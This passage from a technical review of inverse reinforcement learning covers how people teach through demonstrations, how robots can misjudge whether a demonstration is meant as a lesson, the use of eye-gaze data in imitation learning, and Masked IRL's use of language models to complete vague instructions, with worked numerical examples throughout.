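| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits to coloured tiles, after the first one | 82% | 87% |
| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

People who were showing walked over several safe colours when one would do, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and paced back and forth over the boundaries between safe colours. Extra steps didn't lose points in this grid, and the two groups earned about the same number of points. The teachers were therefore mostly choosing among equally good routes, and the experiment doesn't show how much people would sacrifice to teach. The caretaker's detour is a harder test because she loses a point by taking it.

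To check whether the showing group simply behaved more randomly, Ho and colleagues fitted both models to both groups. The ordinary model fitted the doing group better and the teaching model fitted the showing group better, even though the ordinary model could have accounted for random behaviour with a higher noise level.

They then gave the demonstrations to maximum-likelihood IRL, a standard algorithm that looks for the reward weights under which the observed behaviour is most probable. Overall, it came closer to the true weights with demonstrations from the showing group than from the doing group. The algorithm assumes the demonstrator is only doing the task, so an observer can benefit from teaching without knowing about it. The algorithm's only outside help was a rule that coloured tiles could not have positive rewards.

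### Telling the observer that it is a lesson

Does the observer gain anything more by knowing that the demonstrator is teaching? The table shows what the trainee should conclude from each walk if he knows she is teaching, and if he assumes she is just leaving.

| What he sees | Chance that the carpet is harmless, if he assumes an ordinary walk | The same, if he assumes a lesson |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the bare corridor | 43% | 15% |
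| She takes the carpeted corridor | 94% | 99% |

Knowing that she is teaching matters most when she does nothing unusual. In a lesson, her choice of the bare corridor is a fairly strong hint that the carpet has to stay clean, because if walking on it were harmless, she would probably have shown him that. We reason the same way in conversation. If a friend says he ate some of the pizza, we assume some is left, because otherwise he would have said he ate all of it.

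*Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018) tested this with the coloured tiles. New participants watched the 464 demonstrations from the earlier experiment, half from people doing the task and half from people showing it. Each participant saw one demonstration and judged whether each of the three colours was safe. Half of the participants also read that their partner knew about the audience and was trying to show which colours were safe. Both sets of instructions were used with both kinds of demonstration, so some participants wrongly believed they were watching a lesson, and others watched one without knowing it.

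Real teaching multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 1.5, while telling the observer that the demonstration was a lesson multiplied them by only 1.14. If an observer would otherwise judge a colour correctly 75 per cent of the time, real teaching alone would raise that to 82 per cent, telling the observer alone would raise it to 77 per cent, and both together would raise it to 84 per cent.

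The smaller effect is also less certain. It was only just significant at the 5 per cent level, with more than 1,800 observers, four for each demonstration. The instruction raised observers' confidence by 3.6 points out of 100, about as much as real teaching did (3.3 points), but it improved their accuracy far less.

The instruction should help with real lessons and do harm when the demonstrator is only doing the task. The experiment found no clear difference between the two cases. The estimated benefit is slightly larger for real lessons, but the standard error of the difference is larger than the difference, so the experiment could have missed even a fairly large effect. Perhaps the instruction also made people watch more carefully, which would help with any demonstration.

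#### Balancing the task and the lesson

The 2016 model has an odd feature. Its teacher cares only about what the observer will believe, and the cost of a route matters only through the observer's reasoning. With α = 1, a caretaker who knows that the carpet has to stay clean would walk on it in 10 per cent of her lessons, although she does so on only 2 per cent of her ordinary walks. The 2018 model corrects this by giving the demonstrator a combined reward for each step:

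task reward + κ × (increase in the observer's belief in the true reward)

Here κ measures how much the caretaker cares about teaching, and at κ = 0 she is only trying to leave. The detour lowers her reward by 1 but leaves the trainee's belief in the truth at 94 per cent instead of 43, so it is worth taking if κ is above about 2.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) turn the same idea into a general theory of planning in *Communication in Action*. In their theory, people plan with two aims, one for the world and one for another person's beliefs. They fitted it to each participant in the coloured-tile experiment. Including the aim for another person's beliefs greatly improved the fit for people who were showing, but didn't significantly improve it for people who were doing. We would expect this pattern if the request to teach changed what people were planning for.

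They also applied the theory to lessons about the environment, using a second grid in which some tiles sometimes let people jump over dangerous squares. The theory predicts that teachers will make unnecessary or risky jumps, because even a failed jump shows that they expected the tile to work. It accounted for people's behaviour better than simpler models in which the demonstrator plans only for the task or treats the observer as less sophisticated. A teacher can therefore also show how she thinks the environment works. In the examples of overlooked doors and icy roads, observers had to infer this from ordinary behaviour.

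### When both sides share the reward

These models add the wish to teach as a separate assumption. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead derives it from a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. At every step, both see the state and each other's actions. Neither gets anything extra for teaching or learning, but the person has a reason to teach because a robot that has learned her reward will do more of what she wants.

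In their example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ. θ is between 0 and 1, and the robot starts with no idea of its value. The person goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.51, so she very slightly prefers paperclips. If she acts as an expert would on her own, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot learns only that θ is above 0.5, estimates it as 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, worth 1, a robot that assumes ordinary expert behaviour infers that she values the two equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own output is worth 0.02 less, but the combined total is about 4 higher.

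The robot infers that θ is 0.5, which is slightly wrong, but the error doesn't matter here because the robot should make 50 of each for any θ from 4/9 to 5/9. The person is teaching the robot what it needs to know for its next decision, which may be less than her full reward function.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that expert behaviour is not, in general, the best way to teach a robot, even one that expects expert behaviour. In one of their navigation examples, an expert demonstration taught the robot little beyond where the highest reward was. An instructive demonstration visited both areas of high reward and taught the robot more about rewards across the whole map. The researchers conclude that designers should expect users to depart from expert behaviour. Cooperative behaviour can even include doing nothing. In a cooking task from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative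 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the person sometimes waits because picking up an ingredient would be more likely to mislead the robot about the recipe.

They also prove that the two players can play as well as possible using only the current state and the robot's current belief about the reward, which makes the game much easier to solve than most games with hidden information. But this solution assumes that the players coordinate perfectly before the person learns the reward. A real person and robot usually haven't done this, so the robot has to guess how the person will behave.

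### Guessing wrongly about teaching

Losey and O'Malley (2019) write in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction* that robots usually assume a person follows one strategy, although the same action could mean several things. Milli and Dragan (2019) ask in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* which wrong assumption about the person does more harm.

To see what is at stake, suppose the trainee later works in another building, where a carpeted shortcut would save him 2 steps. If the carpet is harmless, the shortcut gains him 2. If it has to stay clean, he loses 1 overall. He should take it if he thinks the chance that carpets are harmless is more than a third. If he assumes that the caretaker was just leaving, he takes the shortcut whichever way she went, since his belief is either 43 or 94 per cent. If he assumes that she was teaching, he takes it only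 when she walked on the carpet. His average gain is then:

| | She was teaching | She was just leaving |
|---|---|---|
| He assumes a lesson | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| He assumes an ordinary walk | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Milli and Dragan prove that the four outcomes always come in this order, though some may be equal:

1. The demonstrator teaches and the observer assumes a lesson.
2. She teaches and he assumes ordinary behaviour.
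3. She just does the task and he assumes ordinary behaviour.
4. She just does the task and he assumes a lesson.

The first outcome is at least as good as the second because its observer responds in the best possible way to a teacher. The second is at least as good as the third because, by definition, a teacher does at least as well as a non-teacher when the observer assumes ordinary behaviour. The third is at least as good as the fourth because its observer responds in the best possible way to ordinary behaviour. This proof holds for any task in which the demonstrator and observer want the same outcome.

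Milli and Dragan conclude that assuming ordinary behaviour is safer. The theorem shows that this assumption has the better worst case, but it compares outcomes, not the losses from each mistake. In the example, the trainee loses 0.32 by missing a real lesson and 0.24 by imagining one, so he should assume a lesson if he thinks the chance that she is teaching is above about 43 per cent.

#### A test on real demonstrations

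Milli and Dragan's stronger evidence comes from human demonstrations. They gave the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment to two simulated observers, one assuming ordinary behaviour and the other assuming teaching, and each had to identify the correct reward function out of the eight. As the theorem predicts, wrongly assuming teaching led to significantly worse results than wrongly assuming ordinary behaviour. Even when people were teaching, the observer that assumed teaching did slightly worse than the other, although this difference was not significant.

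When the demonstrations came from a simulated teacher who followed the teaching model exactly, the observer who assumed teaching did better than the one who did not. So the problem must lie in how real teachers differ from that model. Milli and Dragan found that for 30 per cent of the people asked to teach, the ordinary model fit better. In a simulation where 30 per cent of the teachers were just doing the task, the accuracy of the observer who assumed teaching fell by ten percentage points, to 90 per cent. The other observer's accuracy hardly changed.

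This explains only part of the result, because at 90 per cent the observer who assumed teaching would still have done better. Real teachers must also depart from the model in other ways that nobody has identified. Milli and Dragan gave the observer a model that mixed teaching with ordinary behaviour. This model predicted the demonstrations much better, but the observer's guesses about the reward didn't improve.

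They point out that a model that predicts behaviour better can be worse for inferring the reward. Their proof uses a small invented data set with two possible rewards, where the better predictor leads to worse inferences. The example is slightly unfair because one reward occurs twice as often as the other, while the observer assumes they are equally common. With the correct prior, the better predictor also leads to better inferences. The point still holds when neither model is quite right, as with real people. For example, a model could predict very well how often teachers pace back and forth and still be wrong about the one step that distinguishes two rewards.

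These results seem to conflict with those of the human observers, who did slightly better when they believed they were watching a lesson. One possible reason is that people's expectations of how others teach are more accurate than the formal model. The measures also differ, because Milli and Dragan counted how often the observer's single best guess was right about all three colours, while the participants judged each colour separately.

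The simulations for *Communication in Action* scored observers by the probability they gave to the correct answer, and observers scored higher when they assumed the demonstration was a lesson. That measure can reward overconfidence. If the caretaker is just leaving, a trainee who wrongly assumes a lesson gives the truth an average probability of 61 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for one who assumes an ordinary walk, yet the first trainee makes worse decisions about the shortcut.

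An observer can also infer whether the demonstrator is teaching, along with the reward. Ho and colleagues simulated such an observer with the coloured tiles. It learned more about the reward from people who were showing than from people who were doing, and it judged the people who were showing more likely to be trying to inform. Deliberate pacing over safe tiles thus helps an observer recognise teaching. Taking the bare corridor does not, since the caretaker might take it whether or not she is teaching, and this is the case where the trainee's two assumptions lead to different decisions.

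Milli and Dragan suggest working instead on robots that are easier for people to teach. A simple robot that takes behaviour at face value may be easier to teach because the person can more easily predict what it will conclude.

### Copying the actions or inferring the goal

All these models assume that the observer tries to work out what the demonstrator wants. But someone learning to make a family's tomato soup might just copy each step, which works until an ingredient is missing. In *Exploring How Information Shapes Human Inference from Demonstrations*, Ibs, Schäfer and Rothkopf (2024) tested whether people work out the demonstrator's goal or copy the steps.

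Seventeen participants drove a robot across a grid on an imaginary planet to collect a sample. Different kinds of ground used different amounts of fuel, and participants didn't know these amounts or where the sample was. In each of 32 trials, they saw five routes that were optimal given the true fuel use. They then drove across the same grid and across a rearranged one where each kind of ground used the same amount of fuel as before.

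Ibs and colleagues compared the participants' routes with two models. Maximum entropy IRL inferred the costs, while the other model copied the action the demonstrator had taken in the most similar surroundings. The IRL model generally matched people's routes better in both grids. In the rearranged grid, the copying model fit better for only 19 of 224 routes, and 16 of those came from trials with more than seven kinds of ground.

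This suggests that people usually infer goals, but copy when there are too many features to keep track of. The evidence is thin because there were few participants and few copied routes. An earlier study by Isaac Lage and colleagues, which used similar tasks, found that people copied in some situations. Ibs and colleagues suggest that their participants had little reason to copy, since the copying model produced worse moves than the IRL model in both grids.

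People in these experiments also had simple goals chosen by a researcher. In *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025), participants invented their own. They played a computer game that involves launching a ball at boxes, bins, magnets and conveyor belts. For each level, they made up a goal, described it in words, said how many points each outcome should earn and demonstrated it with at least six shots. One of the 394 resulting goals gave 10 points for landing the ball in a basket and 2 for breaking a box.

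Davidson and colleagues translated each description into a short program that scores any shot. A language model drafted the programs, and the researchers checked the results. They could then calculate the score for all 36,000 combinations of power and angle. To infer a goal from someone's shots, their method computes how probable those shots would be for a noisy player pursuing each candidate goal. It gives some credit for near misses, because people often know what to aim for but miss.

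The method had two to eight candidate goals to choose from, and its accuracy was well above chance in every case but far from perfect. The task was easier than ordinary goal inference because the correct goal was always among the candidates. The written descriptions supplied the candidates, and the shots were needed only to pick out one of them.

The method also assumes that every shot is an attempt to score well. Davidson and colleagues note that some participants may have been teaching, by deliberately showing a range of outcomes. A player who has already landed the ball in the basket might aim the next shot at a box to show that boxes count. The method would assign that shot a lower probability than another one into the basket, although the shot at the box gives a learner more information about the rules.

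## Demonstrators whose gaze is recorded

Someone puts a ladle on a table between a yellow bowl and a red plate. She may want it to the right of the bowl or to the left of the plate. Both goals lead to the same movement, so a robot that watches only her hand can't tell where the ladle should go once the bowl and plate have moved apart. Her gaze may help if she looks mostly at whichever of the two she is placing the ladle next to.

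Saran, Thomaz and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning*. They gave each participant both instructions and had them demonstrate in two ways. In a video demonstration, the participant placed the ladle by hand in front of the robot's camera. In hands-on teaching, the participant moved the robot's arm, which held the ladle. Eye-tracking glasses recorded the participant's gaze 50 times a second. Of the 20 participants, half had used a robot arm before, and 16 gave usable data for this task.

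### What the teachers looked at

Participants spent most of their time looking at objects that mattered for the task. On average, they looked longer at the plate when the instruction mentioned the plate, and longer at the bowl when it mentioned the bowl. The difference was statistically significant in the video demonstrations, but in hands-on teaching it was significant only for the novices.

Gaze is a messier signal in hands-on teaching because people keep glancing at the robot's gripper. In a second task, pouring pasta from cups into bowls, participants' gaze switched between objects 12 times as often in hands-on teaching as in video demonstrations, partly because hands-on demonstrations took minutes and video ones took seconds.

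### From fixation times to a reward

Saran and colleagues used gaze to set the prior in Bayesian IRL. Their reward function gives each object on the table a set of weights, which determine the reward for placing the ladle at various positions around that object. For every pair of objects, the prior penalises any reward function that gives less total weight to the object the teacher looked at longer. The penalty is the ratio of the two fixation times.

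If a demonstrator looks at the bowl for 3 seconds and the plate for 1, a reward that favours the plate gets a penalty of 3, and one that favours the bowl gets none. The published formula uses the negative of the penalty as the prior probability, but a probability can't be negative. If it is meant as a log-probability, a reward with a penalty of 3 is about 20 (e³) times less likely than one with no penalty.

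To test the method, they wrote down a true reward for each instruction and inferred rewards from the demonstrations with and without gaze data. They then used the inferred rewards to place the ladle on 100 simulated tables with the bowl and plate in new positions. The policy loss is the amount of true reward lost by using the inferred one. The placement loss measures how far the ladle ends up from the right spot.

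| Demonstrations | Instruction | Policy loss, without gaze → with gaze | Placement loss, without gaze → with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 video | Bowl | 0.678 → 0.046 | 0.536 → 0.068 |
| 5 video | Plate | 0.036 → 0.021 | 0.064 → 0.045 |
| 5 hands-on | Bowl | 0.619 → 0.329 | 0.494 → 0.291 |
| 5 hands-on | Plate | 0.081 → 0.032 | 0.102 → 0.063 |
| 1 video | Bowl | 0.486 → 0.098 | 0.383 → 0.102 |
| 1 video | Plate | 0.184 → 0.120 | 0.160 → 0.122 |
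| 1 hands-on | Bowl | 0.073 → 0.043 | 0.087 → 0.066 |
| 1 hands-on | Plate | 0.666 → 0.225 | 0.492 → 0.191 |

With five demonstrations, gaze reduced the policy loss by an average of 67 per cent for video and 54 per cent for hands-on teaching. It reduced the placement loss by 59 per cent for video and 40 per cent for hands-on teaching.

Without gaze data, the algorithm did well on one instruction and badly on the other, as we would expect if it had chosen between the two goals more or less arbitrarily. Adding gaze data removed much of the error where it had done badly. However, these results rest on only one or five demonstrations of each kind, and Saran and colleagues call the algorithm a proof of concept.

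### How a look changes the odds

Suppose an observer starts with even odds between the two goals. The ladle's final position doesn't change them, since it is equally likely under both. The observer believes that people look longer at their target object in 75 per cent of demonstrations and longer at the other object in the rest. If the demonstrator looks longer at the bowl, the odds that it is her target become 3 to 1, or a 75 per cent chance. After five such demonstrations the odds are 3⁵, or 243, to 1, and the observer is 99.6 per cent sure, provided that her looks are independent across demonstrations given her goal.

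But the gap is narrow and the bowl is full of pasta, so someone placing the ladle beside the plate may watch the bowl to avoid knocking it over. If people look longer at the object they want to avoid in 75 per cent of demonstrations, the same look at the bowl gives a 75 per cent chance that the plate is the target. After five demonstrations, the first observer is almost certain, wrongly, that the bowl is the target.

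An observer who allows for both habits learns less. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that she habitually watches her target and a 20 per cent chance that she watches the hazard. One look at the bowl then gives a 65 per cent chance that the bowl is her target, and five looks give 80 per cent. Further demonstrations on this table can't raise the probability any higher, because the observer can't tell from them which habit she has.

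An observer can learn about people's gaze habits by recording people whose goals are already known. Saran and colleagues did this by giving participants instructions. The participants mostly watched the target, but people may look elsewhere in other tasks. For example, a driver waiting for pedestrians to cross watches them to avoid hitting them.

Their formula compares the objects' weights directly, which assumes that people look at things they want the ladle to be near. But their written description compares the *size* of the weights. In that version, a long look at the bowl would only show that the bowl matters, and the observer would have to work out from the ladle's position whether she wants the ladle near the bowl or far from it.

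### Adding gaze to the training loss

Saran, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze*, used gaze to train neural networks on recordings of people playing 20 Atari video games. Such a network turns each screen image into a coarse map of activity, which shows roughly which parts of the image affect its output. Their method adds a penalty when the map has little activity where the player was looking. If g is the share of gaze at each location and f is the share of network activity there, the penalty is

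Σ g × log(g / f), where the sum runs over all locations.

If the player looks at only one spot and half of the network's activity is there, the penalty is log 2, or 0.69. If only a tenth is there, the penalty is 2.3. Places where the player didn't look add nothing directly, because people can use information from places they aren't looking at. Training minimises a weighted average of this penalty and the algorithm's ordinary loss. The network runs without gaze data after training.

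They added the penalty to three algorithms. *Behavioural cloning* copies the player's action in each situation. *Behavioural cloning from observation* does the same but has to guess the actions from the images. *T-REX* receives recordings ranked from worst to best and learns a reward function that gives better recordings a higher total. A new agent then learns to play by maximising that reward.

They compared their method with two earlier ones. AGIL gives the network a second pathway that receives the image with everything outside the player's gaze dimmed. Gaze-modulated dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, mostly parts far from the player's gaze. The table shows the average improvement in game score over the same algorithm without additions.

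| Algorithm | Addition | 15 minutes of play | 300 minutes of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Gaze penalty | 95% | 86% |
| | AGIL | 10% | 52% |
| | Second pathway without gaze | 1% | 28% |
| Cloning from observation | Gaze penalty | 161% | 344% |
| | Gaze-modulated dropout | 133% | 212% |
| | Same penalty, with on-screen motion in place of gaze | 134% | 213% |
| T-REX | Gaze penalty | 390% (30 minutes) | 374% |

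These were strong results for 2020, but a few games dominate the averages. In Montezuma's Revenge, the gaze penalty raised behavioural cloning's score from 100 to 1,200 with 15 minutes of play. Without that game, the average improvement falls from 95 to 42 per cent. For T-REX, the largest gain with 30 minutes of play was 3,567 per cent in Frostbite, but the score only rose from 1 to 37, while plain behavioural cloning scored over 1,600. The median improvement for T-REX was about 71 per cent, excluding four games where the original score was zero.

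### Learners that pick up the wrong feature

A robot learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. *CIVIL* (2025) points out that the robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which works until someone moves the bowl. Researchers call this mistake *causal confusion*. As in the ladle problem, the demonstrations fit two explanations that lead to different behavior only in a new situation.

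To test whether networks would rely on the player's previous action instead of the game, Saran, Zhang and colleagues printed that action on the screen. People often repeat an action, so a network can do well on the recordings by using only this label. With the label added, scores fell by an average of 48 per cent for ordinary behavioural cloning and 34 per cent with the gaze penalty.

In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) ran a more thorough test. They recorded 1,160 minutes of skilled play in 15 Atari games and trained eight networks for each method and game. Like the 2020 penalty, their method pushes the network's activity towards the player's gaze, but it also directly discourages activity elsewhere. It includes where the player looked just before and after each moment, with less weight. The table shows the average improvement over behavioural cloning.

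| Method | Normal games | Previous action on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze penalty from 2020 | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| AGIL | 3.5% | 8.0% |
| Gaze-modulated dropout | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| OREO, which hides objects at random and uses no gaze | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| GABRIL with gaze-modulated dropout | 22.7% | 32.7% |

GABRIL helped most when there was a misleading feature to ignore. In Frostbite, the misleading label lowered behavioural cloning's score from 1,652 to 991, and GABRIL raised it to 1,602. In Qbert, GABRIL recovered less than half the loss. In the normal games it did no better on average than OREO, so gaze isn't the only way to get this benefit. In a driving simulator, GABRIL improved on behavioural cloning by about 8 per cent on both familiar and new routes.

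The gaze penalty from 2020 hardly helped on new recordings made by Banayeeanzade and colleagues, although Saran, Zhang and colleagues had reported gains of around 90 per cent on older ones. In the older recordings, the game paused at every frame until the player acted, which gave players time to look at everything important. Banayeeanzade and colleagues made new recordings because ordinary behavioural cloning did badly on the old ones, which made it an easier baseline to improve on.

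They also prove that a policy will ignore misleading features if the player's gaze does not depend on those features and the network's internal representation contains only information that can be recovered from the gaze. They acknowledge that the first condition can fail because even experts get distracted, and they discarded recordings in which this happened. They deliberately relax the second condition, since a network that encoded only gaze would often lack the information it needs to act well.

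#### A robot with two arms

In *Gaze Prompts*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent gain on a physical robot. An operator controlled a two-armed robot while wearing a virtual-reality headset that recorded gaze. During training, the researchers drew a crosshair on the robot's camera image where the operator had been looking. When the robot worked alone, a small network predicted where the crosshair should go.

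Average success across six tasks rose from 26.3 to 56.0 per cent, with 200 demonstrations and 50 test runs per task. Success rose from 18 to 72 per cent at putting a toilet roll on a spindle, but only from 42 to 44 per cent at folding a towel. Zhou and colleagues trained each policy only once and used one type of robot, so the exact figures could change in a repeat.

They also found that operators clearing a table typically looked near the next object 1.7 seconds before grasping it, and near its destination 0.9 seconds before letting go. This early gaze could help a robot that has to react partway through a movement. It matters less for an observer who has the whole recording and can already see where the object went.

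### Better performance is different from the right reward

Most of this work uses gaze to learn a policy, including *GABRIL*, *Gaze Prompts* and the earlier methods that *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) reviews. Gaze helps to estimate the demonstrator's policy from limited data, which Cao and colleagues call the statistical problem. Camera images contain thousands of details, and gaze suggests which of them affect her actions. But even a perfect copy of her policy would not identify the reward that produced it.

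T-REX learns a reward, but Saran, Zhang and colleagues judged that reward by the score of an agent trained on it in the same game. A high score shows that the reward leads to good play in that game, but many different rewards could do the same. T-REX also used information beyond the recordings themselves, because they were ranked by the true game score.

The ladle experiment is much smaller, but it is better evidence that gaze can identify a reward. Its two candidate rewards predict the same movement. The objects were moved for the test, so success depended on which reward the algorithm had inferred, and copying the teacher's movement would not have been enough.

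Predicted gaze can't replace recorded gaze for this purpose. A program given only the positions of the table's contents and the demonstrator's hand will predict the same fixation times whether she has the bowl or the plate in mind, so its prediction can't change the odds between them. The same limit applies to *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (2026), which trains reward models to judge written answers. It builds on a method that adds a program's estimates of how people read each text. These estimates may help a model process language, but they contain no new information about what a particular reader wants.

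### What gaze cannot show

Saran, Zhang and colleagues distinguish *overt* attention, which moves the eyes, from *covert* attention, which doesn't. A demonstrator may also remember where the plate is and not need to look again. So although a long look at an object is some evidence that it matters, the absence of a look is weak evidence that it doesn't. Banerjee and colleagues used a driver's actions to infer her attention as she crossed a patch of ice. A recorded look at the ice would make it less likely that she had overlooked it, but if she never looked straight at it, she might still have seen it from the corner of her eye.

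People also look at things because they need to control them. In *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?*, Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues (2025) asked 16 people to move cutlery with their bare hands and with devices that imitate a robot's body or camera view. Some devices shifted people's gaze from the cutlery and its destination to the gripper. Policies trained on that gaze did worse, sometimes worse than policies trained without gaze. Under the fixation-time rule, a teacher who struggled with the gripper would seem to value being near it.

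People searching for an object look where they expect to find it, so someone looking for a cup may study a table for a long time without caring about the table. In *Predicting Goal-directed Human Attention Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020) applied IRL to eye movements, treating each look as an action with its own reward. They recovered different rewards for different search targets and interpreted the patterns as learned knowledge of where such objects usually are.

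People also look at objects out of habit or because they are brightly coloured. Suppose a yellow bowl is so conspicuous that people whose target is the bowl look at it for 4 seconds on average and at the plate for 1 second. When their target is the plate, they look at the bowl for 2 seconds and the plate for 1.5. Ranking the objects by fixation time would pick the bowl in both cases. An observer who knew these averages could still tell the cases apart, since 2 seconds is short for someone whose target is the bowl.

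Even when gaze identifies the right object, it doesn't show why the person wants it. In *HEIR* (2026), a person asked a robot to "bring me that thing" when a glasses case and a bottle of water were on the same table. Without gaze data, the robot brought the wrong one, and gaze data identified the one she meant. Her gaze would not show whether she wanted the water to drink or for a plant.

Many preferences aren't about anything the demonstrator can look at. The woman walking home through the park might look up at the branches if she likes the trees, or ahead to the far gate if she hopes to meet a friend. But if she walks there to avoid the traffic, the thing she cares about is out of sight, and she may look at the trees only because they are in front of her.

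Eye movements are also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to them. A perverse planner can direct the eyes as well as the hands, so someone who hated the bowl could look at it and put the ladle beside it. An observer rules this out by making an assumption about how people's desires affect where they look. Recordings of people following instructions support that assumption only if those people wanted to follow the instructions.

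## Demonstrations combined with words

The person who puts a ladle between a bowl and a plate could say which of the two she means. When two goals lead to the same movement, a sentence is often the easiest way to tell them apart. But people leave things out when they speak, just as they do when they demonstrate.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee across a table. A laptop lies on the table and a person stands next to it. The user guides the arm in a curve around the laptop and says "Stay away."

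Suppose she has one of six simple goals: to keep the mug close to, or away from, the laptop, the table or the person. Her movement fits two of them, because a curve away from the laptop also brings the mug closer to the person. Her words fit three, because she said to stay away but didn't say from what. Only "stay away from the laptop" fits both her movement and her words.

### Completing the instruction

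Hwang and colleagues use a language model, GPT-5, to fill in the missing words. The prompt describes the scene and gives the instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the demonstration's two end points. Each path is a list of 21 moments, each with 19 numbers that give the position and rotation of the robot's gripper, the positions of the person and the laptop, and the height of the table.

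The model has to explain how the demonstration differs from the shortest path. If the user kept the mug further from the laptop than the shortest path would have, the model changes "Stay away" to "Stay away from the laptop". If the user avoided two objects, the model returns two instructions.

The shortest path represents what she would have done if she had only wanted the mug to arrive. In Jeon and colleagues' terms, it is the alternative she turned down. Hwang and colleagues took this idea from Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*. The inference can be wrong if she curved the path for another reason. For example, if the arm's joints made the straight path awkward, the model will still search for an object that explains the detour.

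The prompt also has to define "away". Distance from the person is measured horizontally, because a person is tall, while distance from the table is measured vertically. If the mug passes high above the table and directly over the laptop, the model should infer that the user wants to avoid the table.

### Making the reward ignore everything else

A second model, GPT-4o, receives the completed instruction and marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant or irrelevant. This list is called a *mask*. For "Stay away from the laptop", a correct mask marks only the positions of the gripper and the laptop as relevant.

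A neural network then learns the reward from the demonstrations. It takes the instruction as an input along with the 19 numbers, so one network can learn many people's preferences. Training minimises

IRL loss + weight × masking loss.

The IRL loss is the usual one for maximum entropy IRL, which is low when the demonstrations are probable under the learned reward. To compute the masking loss, the program takes a state from a demonstration, adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to one irrelevant number, and checks how much the reward changes:

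masking loss = Σ |r(state with number j changed) − r(state)|, where the sum runs over all demonstrated states and all irrelevant numbers j.

The loss is zero only if these changes never affect the reward. After training, the network needs only the state and an instruction as input, and the instruction can be one that wasn't in the training data.

#### A reward with two features

A small example shows what a mask can do. Let the reward be

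a × (distance from the laptop) + b × (distance from the person).

In every demonstration, the laptop and the person are on opposite sides of the path, so moving the mug 1 cm further from the laptop brings it 1 cm closer to the person. This changes the reward by a − b. The observer can work out from her movements that a − b is 2, but can't find a and b separately.

| What she might want | a | b | Gain from moving 1 cm away from the laptop, old layout | The same, with the person next to the laptop |
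|---|---|---|---|---|
| To avoid the laptop | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| To stay close to the person | 0 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Both | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| To avoid both, the laptop more | 5 | 3 | 2 | 8 |

Suppose she only wants to avoid the laptop. A correct mask marks the person's distance as irrelevant. If we treat the two distances as the state, adding a random amount between 0 and 1 to the person's distance changes the reward by half the size of b on average. So among the rewards that fit the demonstrations, the one with b = 0 has the lowest masking loss. Its a must be 2, which resolves the ambiguity.

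A wrong mask marks the laptop's distance as irrelevant and keeps the person's. The same reasoning now gives a = 0 and b = −2. This reward fits the demonstrations perfectly, so they don't reveal the mistake. When the person later stands next to the laptop, the robot will steer the mug towards both.

A mask that keeps both distances leaves every row of the table possible, but an additional demonstration in another layout could still settle the question. Wrongly keeping something is therefore a much less serious mistake than wrongly discarding something, which can exclude the true reward.

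Even a correct mask shows only what matters to the demonstrator, but not how much. In the three rooms L, M and G, even if we knew that she cares which room she is in, r could still be anywhere from −9 to 1.

### How well Masked IRL works

Hwang and colleagues first tested the method in simulation. The five features were the mug's distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and whether the mug was upright. Each feature could be good, bad or irrelevant, which gives 242 possible preferences. They trained each network on 40 of these and adapted it to 30 new ones, with up to ten demonstrations per preference.

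The score was the *win rate*, which is how often the learned reward ranked the truly better of two new paths higher. Masked IRL was compared with a network that received the instruction but no mask, and with one that used *explicit masking*, which sets every irrelevant number to zero before the network receives it.

Masked IRL always performed at least as well as the network without a mask, and up to 15 per cent better. The unmasked network needed about 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well, and explicit masking needed up to a third more than Masked IRL.

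Explicit masking did well with perfect masks but badly with those from the language model, especially when there were many demonstrations. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the network could not learn from numbers that the mask had wrongly removed. The masking loss tolerates mask errors better because it only adds a penalty, which enough evidence can outweigh. In the two-feature example, that evidence would have to come from demonstrations with the person in a different place. If the laptop and the person are always on opposite sides, the penalty leads to the same wrong answer as deleting the number.

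#### Errors in the masks

Hwang and colleagues also measured the masks' *recall* (the share of relevant numbers that the mask kept) and *precision* (the share of kept numbers that were relevant).

| Instruction given to the model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Incomplete, such as "Stay away" | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Incomplete, then completed by GPT-5 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

With complete instructions, the model never discarded relevant numbers, so its only mistakes were the less serious ones of keeping irrelevant numbers. With incomplete instructions, it discarded about a tenth of the relevant numbers. Hwang and colleagues write that completing these instructions improved every measure, but while precision improved, recall fell slightly, by about as much as its standard error. Completing the instructions therefore removed many irrelevant numbers from the masks but did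 not make the masks less likely to exclude the true reward.

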